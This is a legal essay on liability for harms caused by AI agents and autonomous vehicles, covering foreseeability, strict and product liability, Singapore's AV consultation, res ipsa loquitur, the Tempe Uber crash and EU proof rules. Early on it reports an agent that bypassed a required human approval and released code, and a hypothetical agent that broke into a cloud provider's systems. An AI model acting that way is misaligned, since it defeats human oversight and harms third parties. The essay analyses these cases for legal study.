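Some members of IMDA's group thought that foreseeability was a smaller problem than it looks, because a defendant has to foresee only the type of harm, not how it comes about. The leading authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in an explosion. He could recover damages because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, a company that deploys a trading agent should foresee that the agent may lose other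 people's money, even if nobody expects it to lose the money by stealing from their accounts.

This works only if the court describes the harm broadly. Alice's harm looks foreseeable if the court calls it "financial loss", but much less so for an assistant that books classes if the court calls it "identity theft following a break-in". Other members argued that everyone involved has foreseen the risk because everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly. But expecting surprises doesn't identify any type of harm, and the group thought foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone narrowed it down.

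A real incident described to IMDA's group makes it harder to call this kind of behaviour unforeseeable. An agent had fixed a bug in a company's code, but the head of engineering, who had to approve the change, was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval and released the fix. It didn't attack a stranger's servers, but like Alice's agent, it got past a human check when the human was unavailable. Even if a company can foresee such behaviour, it isn't necessarily at fault, because it can take every reasonable precaution and still fail to prevent it.

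Seng and Tan's best answer would be that releasing the agent was itself careless. Courts weigh an activity's risks against its benefits, and convenient class bookings don't justify much risk of a break-in. If Y could not reliably stop its agent from attacking other people's computers, perhaps it should have given the agent fewer powers. Seng and Tan don't make this argument, but it fits their requirement of care in selecting and operating a system. Taken far enough, though, it would make Y liable almost every time its agent did serious harm, so requiring carelessness would make very little difference.

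Contract law could make the outcome even stranger. If Alice's agreement with Z forbids unauthorised access, and the agent's acts count as hers, she could be in breach even though she was careful. The people whose identities were stolen may have no contract with Alice or Y, and could get no compensation.

### The case for liability without carelessness

A 2020 Singapore Academy of Law report compared negligence, product liability and no-fault liability for driverless cars, and IMDA's group drew on it when considering agents. Those who favoured strict liability wanted Z and the other victims to receive compensation without first having to separate the roles of the model, the software around it and Alice's instructions. One company could pay at the start and then recover contributions from others. Supporters also expected strict liability to make developers build better safeguards and define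 their products' purposes more narrowly.

The main argument against strict liability was that nobody could say how far it would extend. Lawmakers have usually reserved it for dangerous activities or defective products, whose possible harms are easier to list. A general-purpose agent might cause losses to thousands of strangers, and companies liable for those losses might decide not to offer one. Some members found a useful analogy in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), under which a landowner can be strictly liable when something dangerous, such as the reservoir water in that case, escapes from the land. Others were reluctant to call AI agents dangerous things.

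Opponents also said that strict liability treats a company that invests in testing the same as one that doesn't. This objection is weak, because the first company should have fewer accidents and so fewer claims to pay. The worry that users will take less care is more serious, although reducing compensation for careless users would deal with some of it.

The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent's action. Z would then recover more easily than the identity-theft victims, who need the help more. Most members thought existing common law could deal with many cases, but accepted that claimants would face serious practical difficulties.

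Product liability is attractive in Alice's case because a court could call an assistant that hacks a cloud provider defective without finding that any engineer was careless. Singapore's present product liability rules are narrow and don't cover losses from AI, and the group advised against new ones without further study. The European Union's revised directive will cover defects in AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Seng and Tan set product liability aside, so their argument that vicarious liability is unnecessary doesn't imply that they oppose product liability.

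### Singapore's plans for driverless vehicles

From 4 May to 30 June 2026, the Ministry of Transport consulted the public on a new law for autonomous vehicles. It proposed moving responsibility from individuals to companies as vehicles stop needing drivers. The company in charge of the technology would need a licence and have to prove its competence. The fleet operator would handle operations and maintenance, including software updates. Safety operators on board and remote operators would be responsible for their own roles.

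The ministry also set out three ways to compensate victims, summarised in Rajah & Tann's *MOT Consults on Proposed Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*. Option A keeps the present fault-based system but sets a deadline for paying undisputed claims. Under Option B, the autonomous vehicle's insurer pays in full if the vehicle caused the accident, then recovers what it can from others at fault. Under Option C, a no-fault scheme, the autonomous vehicle's insurer always pays and recovers nothing. The ministry warned that Option C could make premiums exorbitant or the vehicles uninsurable. According to Hamzah, it also worried that some drivers might deliberately collide with driverless vehicles if victims of those vehicles got better terms.

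The Singapore Academy of Law (2026) sent the ministry the views of 16 lawyers who had attended a roundtable, but stressed that these were not its own position. The personal injury and insurance lawyers among them preferred Option B, with victims claiming against the fleet operator. They opposed a no-fault scheme because they feared fraud and unsustainable costs. They also opposed civil "safe harbours", which would protect companies from claims.

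Rajah & Tann's summary calls Option B fault-based, but to the pedestrian it would look a lot like strict liability. The firm's lawyers expected that a victim would only have to show that the vehicle caused the injury, whether the reason was bad software or a hacker. Compensation could still fall if the victim had been careless too. Businesses and insurers, which can better afford the dispute, would argue about the companies' fault later. Seng and Tan's analysis would still be useful then, but the pedestrian wouldn't have to wait for the result.

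One lawyer at the roundtable thought the law might not need to distinguish the technology company from the fleet operator, since the operator chooses the technology and can control its maintenance by contract. Seng's point about developers may be a reason to distinguish them, because an operator can install an update on time but probably can't decide what the car does when its sensors give conflicting readings.

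The ministry does not appear to have announced which option it will choose. In October the Minister of State for Transport, Baey Yam Keng, said that the government still aimed to introduce the law in 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Pemerintah sasar perkenal undang-undang kenderaan berautonomi pada 2027* (2026). Singapore has had little opportunity to see how the present system treats an injured pedestrian. Charlotte Lim (2026) reports in *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* that the Land Transport Authority's first quarterly report on autonomous vehicles covers seven incidents since July, none of which caused death or injury. The authorities considered two of them breaches of traffic rules.

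## How an injured person could prove fault and causation

Until Singapore passes a new law, a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi would have to prove negligence. The pedestrian probably remembers little except that the car turned left, and most of the evidence would be on the companies' computers. The mistake could be in the code or the training data, or it could be a poor design, a missing safeguard, or two parts that work well separately but fail together.

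Seng and Tan accept that these cases are technically complex and may require costly expert analysis, but they call the difficulties "neither unique nor insurmountable". The pedestrian can ask the court to order disclosure, hire experts to interpret what the companies hand over, and rely on res ipsa loquitur, a rule that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself. IMDA's working group on AI agents was less confident and expected claimants to face serious practical difficulties.

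Disclosure, also called discovery, requires a party to produce documents that may hurt its own case. Here those would include sensor recordings, test results, reports of earlier near misses and the supervisor's shift records. Under the procedural rules that Singapore brought into force in 2022, a court can order a party to produce particular documents, or classes of documents, if the other side identifies them and shows that they matter to the case. Someone on the pedestrian's side therefore has to know what to ask for. A request for "the logs" could yield a large amount of sensor data but no record of the heavy-rain test that the car failed last year.

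Seng and Tan add that making the car a legal agent wouldn't remove this work. To decide whether an artificial agent acted within its authority, a court would probably still need to understand its algorithms, and disclosure would have to come from the people who run the program. Their argument holds for questions of authority but is weaker for a car that runs a red light.

### The dispute over res ipsa loquitur

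*Res ipsa loquitur* means "the thing itself speaks". Casey (2020) recounts in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that the phrase entered accident law through *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and injured a pedestrian. The pedestrian couldn't show what had gone wrong inside. The judges held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence, because barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses if the people inside are careful.

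Courts in Singapore and England require three things before they apply res ipsa loquitur. The defendant must have controlled whatever caused the harm, the accident must be of a kind that doesn't normally happen without carelessness, and the exact cause must be unknown. The defendant can still respond with evidence that it took proper care.

The 2020 Singapore Academy of Law report doubted that claimants could use the rule in driverless car cases, because they couldn't show that the defendant was in control. The taxi raises this problem because the taxi company, the manufacturer and the garage each control part of it.

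Seng and Tan reply in a footnote that the report overlooks how investigators can use detailed, automatic logs to find the component that caused the accident. The court can then apply the rule to whoever was in charge of that component. If the logs show that a badly calibrated sensor fed wrong distances to software that was otherwise working, the pedestrian can seek compensation from the garage.

This answers the objection about control, but it makes it harder to meet the requirement that the cause be unknown. A pedestrian who can tell from the logs exactly what went wrong and why has direct proof and doesn't need the rule. If the logs show nothing useful, the pedestrian can't tell which company was in charge of the failed part. The reply works best when the logs show which part failed but not why.

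Seng and Tan cite Casey for their reply, but Casey's argument differs slightly. Casey compares the car's software to the warehouse in *Byrne v Boadle* and thinks investigators don't need to examine the software. They should instead use the logs to reconstruct the accident and check whether any human was careless. If none was, the court can infer that the car was at fault and leave the manufacturer to rebut that with evidence.

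Casey also addresses control more directly. The American torts scholar William Prosser thought requiring "exclusive control" was misleading, because when a car's axle suddenly breaks, the supplier may be responsible even though someone else was driving. Under the American *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the test is instead whether the evidence sufficiently eliminates other people as the cause. That test would suit the taxi case well, since the pedestrian could rule out the garage and the supervisor without finding the faulty component. But a Singapore court would have to be willing to relax its own test.

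Casey's practical evidence comes from California, where companies testing autonomous vehicles must report collisions. Of at least 120 accidents between 2014 and September 2018, 86 involved a vehicle driving itself, and the vehicle was at fault in two. Casey says authorities assigned blame every time without reading the source code. But the companies wrote the reports, and many of the decisions must have been easy, such as blaming a driver who hits a stationary car from behind. Casey also admits that nobody had formally used res ipsa loquitur in these cases.

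### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. Dashcam footage seemed to show Herzberg stepping suddenly out of the shadows, and Casey says the authorities effectively exonerated Uber after seeing it.

Investigators learned much more from the car's data than from the video. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which published its findings in November 2019, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and it didn't correctly predict her path. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. Uber's engineers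 hadn't designed it to allow for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing.

Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The operator was looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up too late. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's poor oversight of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and weak state regulation.

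The crash at first seemed to raise the concern described in the Academy's report, because an operator, Uber's software and another manufacturer's car were all involved, and a bystander couldn't have said which had failed. Seng and Tan expect logs to help trace such failures, and here the logs traced the failure to perception software that Uber had developed. By then, Herzberg's family would hardly have needed res ipsa loquitur, because they could have pointed to particular decisions, such as disabling the emergency brakes and leaving one inattentive person to make up for it.

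The investigation is weaker evidence that an ordinary claimant could have made the same findings. A federal agency with its own engineers took 20 months to complete it. Uber had settled with the family by the end of March 2018, long before the agency published its findings. American law also bars the agency's conclusions from damages claims, although lawyers may use its investigators' factual reports.

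### Should a court trust the car's records?

Seng's work on evidence covers when courts should believe computer output, including logs. English courts presume at common law that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Seng and Mason complain that judges often treat a computer as reliable because it appears to do what people expect of it, without taking expert advice or reading the technical literature.

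The presumption could hurt the pedestrian's case. Suppose the taxi company produces a record showing that the car braked the moment the pedestrian stepped off the kerb. If the court presumes that the record is right, the pedestrian needs evidence that the computer was faulty, and that evidence is probably on the same computer. The presumption would help the pedestrian if the record showed that the car never braked.

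Seng and Mason also warn that a machine-learning system can be unstable when given a new combination of data. Expert checks of its past decisions may not justify much confidence in the next one. The taxi company could show that the car had recognised a million pedestrians without proving that it recognised the one carrying a large mirror.

Seng and Mason propose treating an AI system rather like a witness, whose experience and qualifications the other side can examine. They would apply the hearsay rule, or something close to it. This rule restricts the use of statements made outside court when nobody can question the person who made them. A car's record that it detected "a cyclist" depends on human judgements, including those of the people who labelled its training images. If the company relies on an automatic analysis but doesn't call the programmer to testify, they would treat the analysis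 as hearsay.

Lord Sales, the UK Supreme Court judge who discussed the article at its 2021 seminar, saw merit in this but doubted that the programmer of a widely used system could appear in every case. He suggested that an expert might examine the assumptions built into the software instead. A strict hearsay rule could also disadvantage accident victims. The pedestrian may need the company's records more than the company does, and the rule could exclude the best evidence of fault unless an exception applied, such as the one for business records.

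Seng's later work keeps the traditional rules but applies them to different kinds of output. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Applying the Traditional Rules of Evidence in the Age of AI*, he considered "recordative, descriptive, predictive, and generative" AI evidence in a talk for the university. For the taxi, these might be the camera footage, the label "cyclist", the path the software expected the cyclist to take, and a chatbot's written account of the crash. A court has much less reason to trust the chatbot's account than the footage.

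Seng's 2025 chapter, *Artificial intelligence as evidence*, recommends analysing the output of automated systems first as ordinary electronic evidence, and only then considering the statistics and algorithms behind it. Its examples include number-plate recognition that places a vehicle at a certain time, and automated recordings of shipping traffic. A court would first ask whether a crash log is complete, unaltered and correctly dated. Even an authentic log may prove only what the software calculated, so an entry showing an empty road doesn't prove that the road was empty.

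Seng is as confident about the existing law of evidence as he and Tan are about negligence. According to NUS Law's announcement of the 2021 seminar, careful use of existing rules could address many of the problems, provided that lawyers and judges understood the technology. Lord Sales thought legislation might be necessary, because courts had already stretched rules made for paper documents to cover computers.

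### When the logs explain little

Uber's system in 2018 had separate stages for detecting an object, classifying it and predicting its path, so investigators could see which stage went wrong. Some newer driving software uses one large neural network to turn camera images into steering and braking. Its logs may contain the images and the resulting commands, with nothing in between that an engineer would recognise as a mistake. The pedestrian can then trace the failure only to the driving model as a whole, which identifies the company to sue but doesn't show whether that company was careless.

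Spending more may not produce a better explanation. Roth observes in *Principles to govern regulation of digital and machine evidence* that some machine-learning output can't be fully explained without giving up the complexity that makes the technology useful. Seng and Mason also accept that even the people who train a neural network may struggle to identify what produced a particular decision.

The pedestrian can sometimes prove fault or causation without explaining how the software reached its decision. To test whether the garage's dirty camera caused the crash, an expert could run the recorded images through the same version of the software, then repeat the test with the dirt digitally removed. If the car stops only in the second test, the dirt probably made the difference. The company's conduct may also show fault, as it did in Tempe. A manager who read three reports of the software failing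 to detect pedestrians and kept the cars on the road was careless, whatever was happening inside the network.

Res ipsa loquitur is less reliable here because it requires an accident that wouldn't normally happen without carelessness. A learned model can make an occasional bad mistake even after its developer has tested it thoroughly, so the mistake alone may not be evidence of negligence. A court might readily infer negligence if the taxi hit someone on an empty crossing at noon, but it should hesitate if the person was crawling across the road at dusk in an animal costume. Seng and Tan's argument about logs and control doesn't address this problem.

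Hiring an expert who can replay a driving model may cost more than the damages for a broken leg, and Seng and Tan don't say who would pay. Res ipsa loquitur helps a poor claimant by making the company answer first, but if the company responds with detailed records of its testing, the claimant will still need an expert.

The English litigation over Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, shows how hard it can be to prove that software caused a loss, even without machine learning. The Post Office had blamed the people who ran its branches for shortfalls in their accounts, and 555 of them sued. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. The Post Office had at first resisted disclosing its supplier's log of known errors. The claimants needed outside funding, which a single injured pedestrian would be unlikely to attract.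 Legal and funding costs took most of the £57.75 million settlement.

### Europe's rules on proof

Changing to product liability doesn't automatically solve these problems. Casey argues that American product liability, though called strict, usually depends on the same questions about reasonable design as negligence does. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive has a test of defect that is more generous to claimants, and it also changes how they can prove a defect.

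Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The taxi's manufacturer would therefore risk this presumption if it lost the logs.

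Article 10 also requires a court to presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it did not comply with mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

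The most important provision for learned models covers claimants who still find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or the causal link after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. They need only show that the defect or link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The defendant can rebut any of the presumptions.

The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles res ipsa loquitur, but the pedestrian wouldn't have to show who controlled the car or that anyone was careless. The rule would probably cover a pedestrian hit at an empty crossing at noon. The case of the pedestrian in a bear costume would remain difficult, because a court might not consider a car defective for misidentifying someone dressed that way.

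Driverless cars already on the road fall under the older law, because the new rules apply only to products marketed after 9 December 2026. The directive covers people who suffer death, injury, property damage or the loss of private data. Traders who lose money because of a faulty program still have to seek compensation some other way.

The European Commission had proposed similar help for negligence claims. Its draft AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The directive was the European measure closest to Seng and Tan's approach, since it would have kept the requirement of fault and made fault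 easier to prove. Without it, a pedestrian in Europe gets the new help in a claim against the car's manufacturer, but a claim that the taxi company gave one supervisor too many cars to watch still depends on each country's ordinary rules of proof.
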